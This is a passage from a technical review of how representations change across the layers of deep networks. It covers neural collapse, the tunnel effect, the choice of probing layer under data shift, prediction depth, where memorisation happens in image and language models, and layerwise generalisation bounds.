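*Spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* classifies networks by the noise in their training and the strength of their nonlinearity. With some combinations of the two, all layers improve the separation equally, while with others the shallow layers or the deep ones improve it more.

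He and Su did not explain the regularity, and most later theory concerns deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) showed that the variation within classes shrinks geometrically from layer to layer in these networks, under certain assumptions about the data and the trained weights. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derived the rate from a theory of training instead.

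Their main assumption is a symmetry in the data. Swapping two classes, or two examples of one class, must leave the pattern of similarities between inputs unchanged. Two numbers then describe how strongly the inputs vary between classes and within them. Every layer multiplies the first by a factor t_B and the second by a smaller factor t_W, and these factors are the same at every depth (apart from a scaling that affects both equally). After l layers,

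ratio = ratio at the input × (t_W / t_B)^l

In wide networks, depth and width affect total compression almost entirely through their ratio, so doubling both leaves the compression about the same. Gawade and colleagues trained linear networks whose compression followed the predicted factor after a slower start in the first layers. Real data lack the symmetry that the theory assumes. This assumption makes the class averages perfectly evenly spaced from the start, so the theory explains only how variation within classes shrinks.

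As with Henry's measure of separation, a better ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the classes are more readable. In a linear network, the ratio improves at every layer, even though no layer can make a class linearly readable if it wasn't already linearly readable at the input.

The same can happen late in an ordinary network. Suppose two classes are normally distributed along some direction, centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold at zero already misclassifies fewer than one example in a million, so halving the standard deviation reduces the ratio from 0.04 to 0.01 but hardly changes a probe's accuracy.

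### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, argued that large image classifiers divide into two parts. The early layers, which they called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, which they called the tunnel, compress the representations and add little accuracy.

They placed the start of the tunnel at the layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, and also reported the result for a 98% cutoff. CIFAR-100, one of their datasets, has small images like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

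| Network | Training data | Layer reaching 95% | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

The tunnel's boundary is clear in VGG-19, where it falls at the same layer under both cutoffs. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the stricter cutoff shortens the tunnel from 14 layers to 5. The accuracy gap left by the 95% cutoff can also matter. If a network's final accuracy is 93%, a probe at the start of its tunnel may score only 88%.

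In the tunnels of VGG-19 and the fully connected network, the numerical rank fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. ResNet-34 kept a higher rank, with a spike at layer 29. Masarczyk and colleagues then trained new probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100, which the networks had not been trained on. The probes' accuracy fell across the tunnel along with the rank, and in most experiments it was highest at the last layer before the tunnel.

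In the fully connected networks, the tunnel began at the fourth layer however many layers followed, so adding depth only made it longer. Training on fewer classes also tended to lengthen the tunnel. For example, ResNet-34 reached the 95% cutoff at layer 17 when trained on all ten classes of the CINIC-10 dataset, but at layer 9 when trained on five.

Although the tunnel's weights changed little during training, resetting them to their starting values made the network much less accurate. Shorter versions of VGG-19 trained from scratch did about as well as the full network, as long as they had at least as many layers as the extractor. So the task does not require the extra layers, but a network trained with them depends on them. The same distinction applies to the experiments that removed layers from language models.

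In another experiment, Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. Swapping the tunnels from before and after the second task hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the tunnel compresses whatever it receives in much the same way. They then took the extractor from after the second task and fitted a new classifier for the first five classes. It scored 74.4% on the extractor's last layer, but 56.1% when the representations also passed through the first task's tunnel.

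### How common tunnels are

All these experiments used images of 32 × 32 pixels. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of conditions with 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes. They trained most of the networks on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Some of the networks were vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. The researchers probed each network on eight other datasets.

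They measured the tunnel by its effect on transfer:

performance retained = 100 × (accuracy at the last layer before the output) / (best accuracy at any layer)

If a probe for flower species peaked at 60% in a middle layer and ended at 45%, the network would retain 75% of its performance. Averaged over the eight datasets, the networks fell into four groups:

| Tunnel | Performance retained | Networks |
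|---|---|---|
| Strong | Below 80% | 39 |
| Medium | 80% to 90% | 13 |
| Weak | 90% to 95% | 8 |
| Negligible | 95% or more | 4 |

Tunnels are therefore not universal, though 60 of the 64 networks had at least a weak one. These counts depend on which experiments the researchers chose, so they do not estimate how common tunnels are in practice. For instance, half of the networks were trained without augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the training images), although most practitioners would use it. The measure also compares the last layer with the best of many layers, so random variation between probes can make a tunnel appear slightly stronger than it is.

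Comparisons that change one factor at a time are more informative:

| Change | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| Adding augmentation | 64% → 78% |
| Using 11 layers instead of 17 in a VGG-type network | 69% → 89% |
| Leaving out the first two pooling steps, which shrink the image | 65% → 84% |

Each change helped a lot, but even with augmentation, the average of 78% still counts as a strong tunnel.

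Harun and colleagues also tested the effect of the number of classes separately from the number of images by dividing a fixed training set of 10,000 images into 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes made the tunnel much weaker, while more images per class had a relatively small effect. One plausible reason is that a layer needs more directions to separate 100 classes than 10, and those extra directions may also be useful for other images.

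Higher image resolution had a small effect on the share of performance retained but a large effect on a second measure, which multiplies accuracy above chance on the training classes by accuracy above chance on the new data. Higher resolution therefore seems to have improved the networks' features in general more than it reduced the decline in late layers.

The results also suggest that accuracy on the training task may not be a reliable way to locate the tunnel. In a 17-layer network trained on small images, probes reached 95% of the final accuracy at layer 14, but transfer had been getting worse since layer 9.

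Harun and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the tunnel exchange with ResNet-18 on the two halves of ImageNet-100. On small images, accuracy on the first task fell from 64% to 38% when they paired its extractor with the second task's tunnel, so the later layers in this network had learned something specific to their task.

They also tested eight widely used models trained on ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Only the two ResNet-50 models, one trained with labels and one without, had a tunnel, and it was weak.

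Harun and colleagues revised the tunnel hypothesis based on these results. In their version, the extractor gets longer as the training data become more diverse, and with enough diversity it takes up the whole network. This fits the results better than the original claim, but it is hard to test precisely because "diversity" covers the number of classes, augmentation and resolution, which have no common scale. Depth and pooling also changed the tunnel, although neither is a property of the data.

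### Softmax temperature

A setting in the training procedure can strengthen the compression even when the data and the architecture stay the same. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, varied the temperature T in the output step:

probability of class i = exp(e_i / T) / Σ exp(e_k / T)

Here e_i is the score for class i, and the sum runs over all classes. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88% when T is 1 but only 55% when T is 10. A network trained at a high temperature therefore has to produce much larger scores to reach the same confidence. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the network does this mainly by strengthening a few directions that line up from one layer to the next. These directions soon dominate the representation, and its numerical rank falls.

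| Network and training data | Rank of the final scores | Share of the best transfer accuracy lost by the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 9 → 9 | 29% → 54% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 99 → 72 | 16% → 51% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 99 → 27 | 5% → 50% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 947 → 128 | 5% → 22% |

In each cell, the first number comes from ordinary training and the second from training that starts with small scores, like those a high temperature produces.

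This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different architectures that compression harms transfer. But rank cannot be the whole explanation, because the loss nearly doubled in ResNet-18 while the rank of its final scores stayed at 9.

On CIFAR-10, however, VGG-19 lost 64% of its best transfer accuracy with either kind of training. Masarczyk and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, which already produces small scores at the start of training. VGG-19 provides the best-known example of a tunnel, but it is unusually prone to forming one.

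A rank of 128 is also far below the 999 that neural collapse would give for 1,000 classes. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, suggest why deep networks might end up with so few directions. In their simplified model, the layers are linear and training can freely adjust the inputs to them. A weight matrix of fixed size can stretch two directions more than it can stretch nine, and this advantage multiplies with every layer. With ten classes and ten layers, an arrangement in two directions produces scores about 1,800 times as large as neural collapse does from weights of the same size. In the limit of great depth, the best symmetrical arrangement places the classes evenly around a circle. With ten classes, each would then be 36 degrees from its neighbours, instead of the 96 degrees that neural collapse gives.

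Not every deep network will necessarily end up this way. Garrod and colleagues also show that a wide network with random starting weights tends towards neural collapse early in training.

Compression can help a network detect unfamiliar inputs, because an image from another class is more likely to stand out when familiar images form tight clusters. Masarczyk and colleagues trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and tested how well it could pick out images from CIFAR-100. With the training that compresses more, the chance that the network ranked a random CIFAR-100 image as more unusual than a random CIFAR-10 image rose from 74% to 86%. "Out-of-distribution performance" can therefore refer either to detecting unfamiliar data or to transferring to it, and the two may change in opposite directions.

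### Middle layers of large pretrained models

Many people use large pretrained models to get general-purpose representations, usually by fitting a probe to the last layer. Skean and colleagues compared all the layers of several language models on 32 tasks, including classifying texts and grouping them by topic. On nearly every task, an earlier layer did better than the last. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle.

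Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer of a language model is too specialised for its training task. To test whether the same holds for image models, they probed five vision transformers on ImageNet-1K. In four of them, accuracy rose through to the last layer. The exception was AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token. They concluded that this kind of training gives the middle layers their advantage.

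That can't be the only cause, since they also report the advantage in BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. ImageNet-1K may also be too similar to the vision models' training data to expose a weakness in their last layers. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) tested vision transformers on more varied images and identified the difference between the training data and the new data as the main reason deep layers do worse.

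Neuroscience research also provides support. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and found evidence that the middle layers of language models match brain activity better than the other layers do.

### The best layer under data shift

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 probes on 15 vision models and 9 language models. They probed the residual stream after each layer and seven other points inside the layer, such as the output of its attention step.

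In the paper's most controlled experiment, probes were trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested on versions damaged by blur, noise, snow or low contrast. As the damage worsened, the best place to probe moved to earlier layers, and its advantage over the final residual stream grew.

They also trained a model further on new data. When the new images were very different from the original training data, accuracy peaked in the middle layers before this extra training and rose steadily towards the last layer afterwards. The decline in late layers therefore seems to depend on how well the model's training matches the new data, not on depth alone.

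The evidence across datasets is less clear. The gain from choosing the best layer and reading point was larger on datasets where the final residual stream scored lower, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Part of this correlation arises because high scores leave less room for improvement. For example, the final residual stream of one DINOv3 model already scored 99.7% on a set of flower photographs, so no other choice could add more than 0.3 points.

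Models with more extensive training also gained less from a better choice. On average, it removed 15.7% of the errors of the ViT models, which had the least training, but only 7.6% of the errors of the DINOv3 models, which had the most. This fits the idea that broad training covers more kinds of images, but the models also differ in design and training method.

In eight of the nine language models, moving to the best layer helped at least as much as moving to the best reading point within the last layer. Choosing both together always helped more than either. Odonnat and colleagues also compared two readings taken 60% of the way through the network with the final residual stream:

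| Reading at 60% depth | Change in accuracy across nine models |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | −1.1 to +1.3 points |
| Normalised vector entering the feedforward network | +2.0 to +3.5 points |

The residual stream's gain at this depth is much smaller than 16%, the top of Skean and colleagues' range. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because Skean and colleagues picked the best layer after seeing the scores and tested different models on a broader set of tasks.

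The normalised vector is the residual stream after the attention step, rescaled for each token, so it probably contains little information that the stream lacks. It may have an advantage because the study averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text, and without rescaling, a few tokens with very long vectors can dominate the average.

In vision models, linear probes usually scored best inside the feedforward network, most often in the last layer. Representations there generally have more dimensions than the residual stream, which gives a probe more features to use. A higher score there therefore doesn't show that the network loses the information when it writes back to the stream.

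### Choosing a layer to read from

The last layer is a reasonable default when the new data closely resemble the training data and the task is the same. Otherwise, it is worth comparing several layers on labelled examples from the intended use, because comparing them on familiar data can favour the wrong layer. For example, a layer chosen using undamaged CIFAR-10 images would tend to be too late in the network for the damaged images.

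The final evaluation should use separate examples, because the best of many layers will look better than it really is on the data used to choose it. Odonnat and colleagues report gains for the best layer and reading point that have this bias, and they describe these gains as upper bounds.

If there are no labelled examples for comparing layers, the normalised vector at 60% depth is a sensible starting point for classifying text. Using it for every model captured 86% of the gain from the best choice for each model. It was selected after the results on the same tasks were known, so it may do less well on others.

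*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that combining several layers can improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but the best combination changed with the dataset the model treats as familiar. The layers may therefore need to be chosen again for a new collection of images.

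## Prediction depth, memorised examples and generalisation bounds

The best layer to read can also differ from one input to the next. A network may group a clear photograph with others of its class after a few layers, but assign a confusing one to its final class only near the output. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) used this difference to measure each example's difficulty, and called the measure prediction depth. Their results are also relevant to whether networks memorise odd training examples in their last layers.

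### Calculating prediction depth

The calculation uses nearest-neighbour probes:

1. Run the training set through the finished network and store every example's representation at each layer, including the input and the output.
2. Run the example of interest through the network. At each layer, find the 30 training examples whose representations are closest to it.
3. Take the most common label among those 30 as the layer's prediction.
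4. Find the earliest layer from which all the probes agree with the network's final answer.

Suppose a network with six layers classifies a photograph of an animal in a meadow as a deer:

| Layer | Most common label among the 30 neighbours | Agrees with the final answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Frog (11 votes) | No |
| 1 | Frog (12) | No |
| 2 | Deer (13) | Yes |
| 3 | Horse (16) | No |
| 4 | Deer (18) | Yes |
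| 5 | Deer (25) | Yes |
| 6 | Deer (30) | Yes |

The prediction depth is 4. The match at layer 2 does not count, because the probe's answer at layer 3 differs from the network's again. The depth would still be 4 if the animal were really a horse, since the method compares the probes' answers with the network's answer, not with the correct label.

Baldock and colleagues considered using linear probes to measure prediction depth but found them too powerful. In VGG16, a linear probe could separate all the CIFAR-10 training images by class after the first convolution. A nearest-neighbour probe succeeds only once images of a class lie close together, so prediction depth measures the layer at which an example joins a cluster. A linear probe may be able to identify the example's class well before that layer.

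### What prediction depth goes with

Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet18, VGG16 and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers on four sets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). For each combination of architecture and dataset, they trained 250 networks, each time holding out a random tenth of the training images.

Average prediction depth was lowest on Fashion-MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which matches how hard the tasks seem. Images with a high prediction depth in one network also tended to have a high depth in networks with different random starting weights or a different architecture. The agreement was stronger between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the fully connected network.

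Predictions with a low depth were more often correct and more consistent across networks. When most networks gave an image the same answer at a low depth, nearly all networks gave that answer. However, some images received the same wrong answer at a low depth from many networks.

Images with low prediction depth also reached their final predictions earlier in training and had larger output and input margins. The output margin is the difference between the two highest class scores, and the input margin is roughly the smallest change to the image that would alter the prediction. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, prediction depth had a correlation of about −0.7 with the logarithm of each margin.

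Baldock and colleagues tested the link with margins by training a network with a loss and an optimiser that do not encourage large margins. Images then clustered by class only in the very last layers. However, the network's accuracy also fell from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the clustering may have come later because the network had learned less.

An image can have one depth when it is in the training set and another when it is held out. Baldock and colleagues used this to separate four kinds of example, which they illustrated with birds from CIFAR-10:

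| | Low depth in training | High depth in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Low depth when held out** | Easy (small garden birds) | Looks like another class (birds against a blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes) |
| **High depth when held out** | Ambiguous without its label (ostriches) | Ambiguous (unclear photographs, rare kinds of bird) |

On the 100 images that best fitted the "ostrich" description, the full ResNet18 was right 25% of the time and a nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. This method can't select such images from new, unlabelled photographs, because it requires their depth in training, which depends on their true labels. A low training depth also means that early probes tend to favour the true label, so the selection favours the layer 4 probe.

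In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) built DifficultyEyes, an interactive tool that compares an image's prediction depth with two other measures of difficulty: the share of its nearest neighbours in raw pixels that have a different label, and the disagreement among people who labelled it. They tried it on a VGG16 and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each with about 50 human labels.

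Some images were easy by all three measures but still misclassified. One was a truck without a cabin, which the network classified as a ship at a very low depth, so a low depth doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Other images were easy for people and typical of the data but had a high depth, often because of text or a cluttered background. Meng and colleagues treat such explanations as hypotheses for further tests.

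### Do late layers memorise?

A network has memorised a training example if it predicts the example's label only because that example was in the training set. Researchers often force memorisation by giving some images random wrong labels.

When Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, probes in the early layers of VGG16 predicted the original classes of the mislabelled images. Only probes in later layers predicted the randomised labels. The researchers took this as support for the view that early layers generalise and later layers memorise.

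The probes cannot settle the matter alone. An early layer might add a small mark that identifies one particular cat without changing its nearest neighbours, and a later layer might use that mark to answer "truck". The probes would register only the later step, although the network needs both. Interventions on the network test this more directly:

| Intervention | If the memorised answers disappear | If they survive |
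|---|---|---|
| Rewind a layer to its weights from earlier in training | The network needed what this layer learned since then | It did not need it |
| Reset a layer and retrain it on correctly labelled examples only | Inconclusive, as retraining may have reached a different solution | The other layers hold enough information |
| Remove units | The network needed these units | The remaining units are enough |

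*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) provides the main evidence for late memorisation. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues trained networks on partly shuffled labels until the networks fitted nearly all the labels, then measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes at each layer. In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, the early layers hardly changed. Images with shuffled labels became separable by those labels only in the late layers, where they also became harder to separate by their true labels.

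They then rewound single layers. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its best value during training, even though the three fully connected layers after it kept their final weights.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, reached a different conclusion after training two ResNets and a vision transformer on data with 10% wrong labels. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on accuracy for the mislabelled images. The layers that did matter varied between networks and were mostly the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.

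The two rewinding results can both be right. Stephenson and colleagues measured test accuracy, which can recover once the memorised labels have less influence, whereas Maini and colleagues checked whether the memorised answers survived. Stephenson and colleagues also trained for up to 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 50 for Maini and colleagues. They shuffled a larger share of the labels too (half, in one experiment), which gives the late layers more to fit.

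Maini and colleagues found stronger evidence by resetting one layer of ResNet-9 at a time and retraining it on correctly labelled images alone. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the layer's new weights had not been trained on those images. For this to happen with the last layer, the earlier layers must already have given a cat labelled "truck" a representation similar to those of trucks.

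Maini and colleagues then removed units (whole channels in convolutional layers) one by one, starting with those that mattered most to a given image, until the network's prediction changed. This took 5.1 removals on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one, and the units were scattered over many layers. They conclude that a few units in various layers hold each memorised example. But a small margin could produce the same numbers. If a mislabelled image lies close to the boundary between two classes, almost any damage will change the prediction, whether or not the removed units specialise in that image.

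Their last experiment shows that training can confine memorisation to chosen units. In example-tied dropout, some units are always active, and each training image also has a few units that are active only when the network trains on that image. After training ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, they switched off all of the image-specific units:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images | 99.3% | 3.1% |
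| Correctly labelled training images | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Test images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

Most of the correctly labelled images that the network lost were ambiguous, exceptional or in fact mislabelled in the original data. This is good evidence that memorisation and general features can be kept apart, though ordinary training may not do so.

Late layers also don't erase what the network learned about the true classes. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the layers of networks trained on wrong labels still support generalisation to the true ones, without any change to the weights. This suggests that memorising a wrong label involves many layers, and that its effect on the clusters becomes visible in the late ones. Zhang and colleagues' finding that early layers largely determine which examples become "confusing samples" is consistent with this.

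### Memorised text in language models

Language models can recite passages from their training data word for word. Studies also disagree about which layers are involved in this. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts earlier work that linked recitation to the lower layers with a 2025 study by Menta and colleagues, who reduced it by switching off attention in the highest layers while preserving the model's general performance.

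Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked at how memorisation develops during training. They studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For any training update, they split the change in the loss on a passage into three factors:

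change in loss = −(sensitivity of the loss) × (size of the update) × (cosine between their directions)

They call the cosine "alignment". A positive value means that the update improves the prediction, and the total can be divided among the layers. In Pythia-1B, the alignment of updates from a passage itself was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, about 0.25 for rarer memorised passages, and about 0.18 for passages the model did not memorise. The difference was concentrated in the lower layers. Changing a small set of influential parameters, mostly in those layers, removed the memorisation from the final model.

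Much of this happened early. The loss on memorised passages separated from the loss on the others within the first 1% of training, before the model's score on a basic grammar test levelled off. In contrast, networks learn the mislabelled images only after they have learned general features.

The numbers are estimates because Pythia's developers did not release the optimiser's internal state. Eichin and colleagues instead simulated updates at the saved checkpoints and inserted the passages themselves, using only 32 of each type. The successful intervention is therefore more convincing evidence for lower layers than these numbers are.

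Experiments on other models gave different results. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined a language model in which reinforcement learning had activated memorised answers. Resetting the feedforward weights of layers 18 to 20 to their values before that training did more damage than resetting layers 21 and 22, but accuracy was still 86%, so other layers could evidently produce most of the answers. In image generators, by contrast, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) found that suppressing the shallow layers that connect the prompt to the picture reduced memorisation far more than suppressing deep ones.

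A probe may detect memorisation at a layer that isn't the source of the recitation. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained a probe on Pythia-70M to recognise memorised passages, then removed the probe's direction from the residual stream at the layer where the probe worked best. The signal at that layer fell by three quarters and partly returned two layers later. The model still recited the passages, and the probability of each correct token fell by at most about 11%.

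Whether memorised text can be erased without harming the model also depends on the text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times, either unaltered or with random tokens attached. Removing units could erase the random tokens with little harm to the models, but erasing the unaltered stories also damaged the models' general ability. The stories share grammar and vocabulary with the rest of the training data, so the models may not store them separately.

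Their remedy resembles example-tied dropout. Each repeated passage activates its own set of units during training. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, dropping these units closed more than half of the loss gap between repeated and unseen passages, and the loss on unseen text stayed as low as with ordinary training.

Starting a recitation may also require different components from continuing one. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found that circuits that start a recitation can also continue it, but circuits that only continue it cannot start it. Two experiments could therefore find different layers simply because one measured the first memorised token and the other measured the later ones.

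### Deriving a bound from information loss

Memorisation makes the training loss lower than the loss on new data. Information theory can give an upper bound on this generalisation gap, based on how much the trained weights depend on each training example. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (He, Yu and Goldfeld, 2024) extended this approach to the layers of a network.

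Let W be the trained weights and (X_i, Y_i) the i-th of n training examples with its label. The argument has four steps:

1. Compare two situations. In one, the network with weights W receives training example i. In the other, it receives a fresh example from the same distribution. The average losses in the two situations differ only because W depends on example i.
2. If the loss has no heavier tails than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the two averages differ by at most √(2σ²D). Here D is the KL divergence between the two situations, each taken as a joint distribution of weights, input and label. It equals I(X_i, Y_i; W), the information that the weights carry about example i.
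3. Anyone who knows the weights can compute the loss from the label and any layer's representation, without the original input. The same inequality therefore holds with the input replaced by the representation at layer l, which gives a divergence D_l.
4. Both situations pass through the same layers, and by a version of the data-processing inequality, processing two distributions in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart. So D_l cannot increase with depth.

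For a network with L layers, the result is

- |gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ²·D_l), summed over the training examples
- D_L ≤ … ≤ D_1 ≤ D_0 = I(X_i, Y_i; W)

For a loss between 0 and 1, σ is at most ½. If D_0 is 0.08 nats for every example, the bound from the input is 0.2. If only 0.02 nats remain at the last layer, the bound from that layer is 0.1.

The training examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and new data must come from the same distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover out-of-distribution data. It bounds the average gap over many training runs for a plain stack of layers. If every layer is one-to-one, the bound is the same at every depth.

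### How much each layer tightens the bound

The inequality allows D_l to shrink but does not require it to. For a guaranteed reduction, He, Yu and Goldfeld consider networks with random noise or dropout, where each layer multiplies part of the divergence by a factor below 1. With a dropout rate of δ and d units, the factor is

1 − δ^d

With a dropout rate of one half and two units per layer, the factor is 0.75, and ten such layers reduce this part of the divergence to about 6%. With ten units per layer, ten layers leave 99% of it. With 100 units, each factor is within 10⁻³⁰ of 1. The guaranteed reduction is therefore negligible for layers of realistic width, unless the dropout rate is extremely close to 1. It also does not apply to the information that the weights carry about the labels, because the labels do not pass through the layers.

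An earlier bound, from Zhang, Liu and Tao's *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (2018), falls exponentially with the number of layers that lose information. They argue that convolutional and pooling layers always count, because the output of such a layer doesn't fully determine its input. But a layer can merge inputs without losing the relevant information. The hidden layer of the XOR network merges inputs and still keeps the whole bit about XOR. He, Yu and Goldfeld accordingly note that the guaranteed factor is 1 for layers without randomness.

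### The funnel layer

He, Yu and Goldfeld's other bound replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. It requires that neither the loss nor the activation functions change faster than some fixed rate. Up to a constant, the bound at layer l is the average of

max(1, S_l) × W_l

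where W_l is the distance between the representations of training and fresh examples (with their labels), and S_l is the most that the layers after l can stretch a difference.

A layer can push points apart, so W_l may rise with depth. He, Yu and Goldfeld conclude that the bound may be smallest at a middle layer, which they call the generalisation funnel layer. They suggest that this layer influences generalisation more than the others do.

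Their formula does not support a special role for a middle layer. The layers after l cannot stretch differences by more than a factor of S_l, so the distance at the last layer is at most max(1, S_l) × W_l, which is the bound at layer l. The last layer therefore always gives the smallest bound, though an earlier layer can tie with it.

In a numerical example with ten linear layers, they report a funnel at layer 3, 5 or 7, depending on how they set the weights. They leave S_l out of the calculation because they assume it is at most 1. But in these networks, the product of the scale factors up to the funnel is a fifth of the product over all layers, so the later factors must multiply to 5. With S_l included, the bound at the supposed funnel is about 1.4 times the bound at the last layer. A middle layer might still be useful in practice if its distance is easier to estimate from data.

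### Why a smaller bound does not favour deeper networks

The chain of inequalities compares the layers of one trained network, not networks of different depths. A deeper network would have different weights and could depend more on its training examples. In the simple classification problem that He, Yu and Goldfeld solve exactly, the tightest bound is the same whatever the depth.

He, Yu and Goldfeld give a numerical example in which adding a layer tightens the generalisation bound. They start with layers of 10, 20 and 2 units and insert a layer of d units after the first. The bound tightens if d is small enough, and the best value is d = 1. However, their estimate of the information in the weights grows with the number of weights, and adding a one-unit layer cuts that number from 240 to 70, so much of the improvement may come from having fewer weights. They attribute the preference for a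 single unit to their worst-case estimate and leave open how widely the advantage of deep, narrow networks applies. They also prove that the bound shrinks with depth for an idealised training method called the Gibbs algorithm.

Even if the bounds could be validly compared, the network with the smaller bound might not generalise better. For example, a network with a bound of 0.3 and a true generalisation gap of 0.2 generalises worse than one with a bound of 0.5 and a true gap of 0.05.

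A small generalisation gap does not guarantee a small test error, because test error is training error plus the gap. Zhang, Liu and Tao note that, in their own result, enough layers that lose information bring the gap to zero because the output no longer depends on the input, so the network does no better than guessing.
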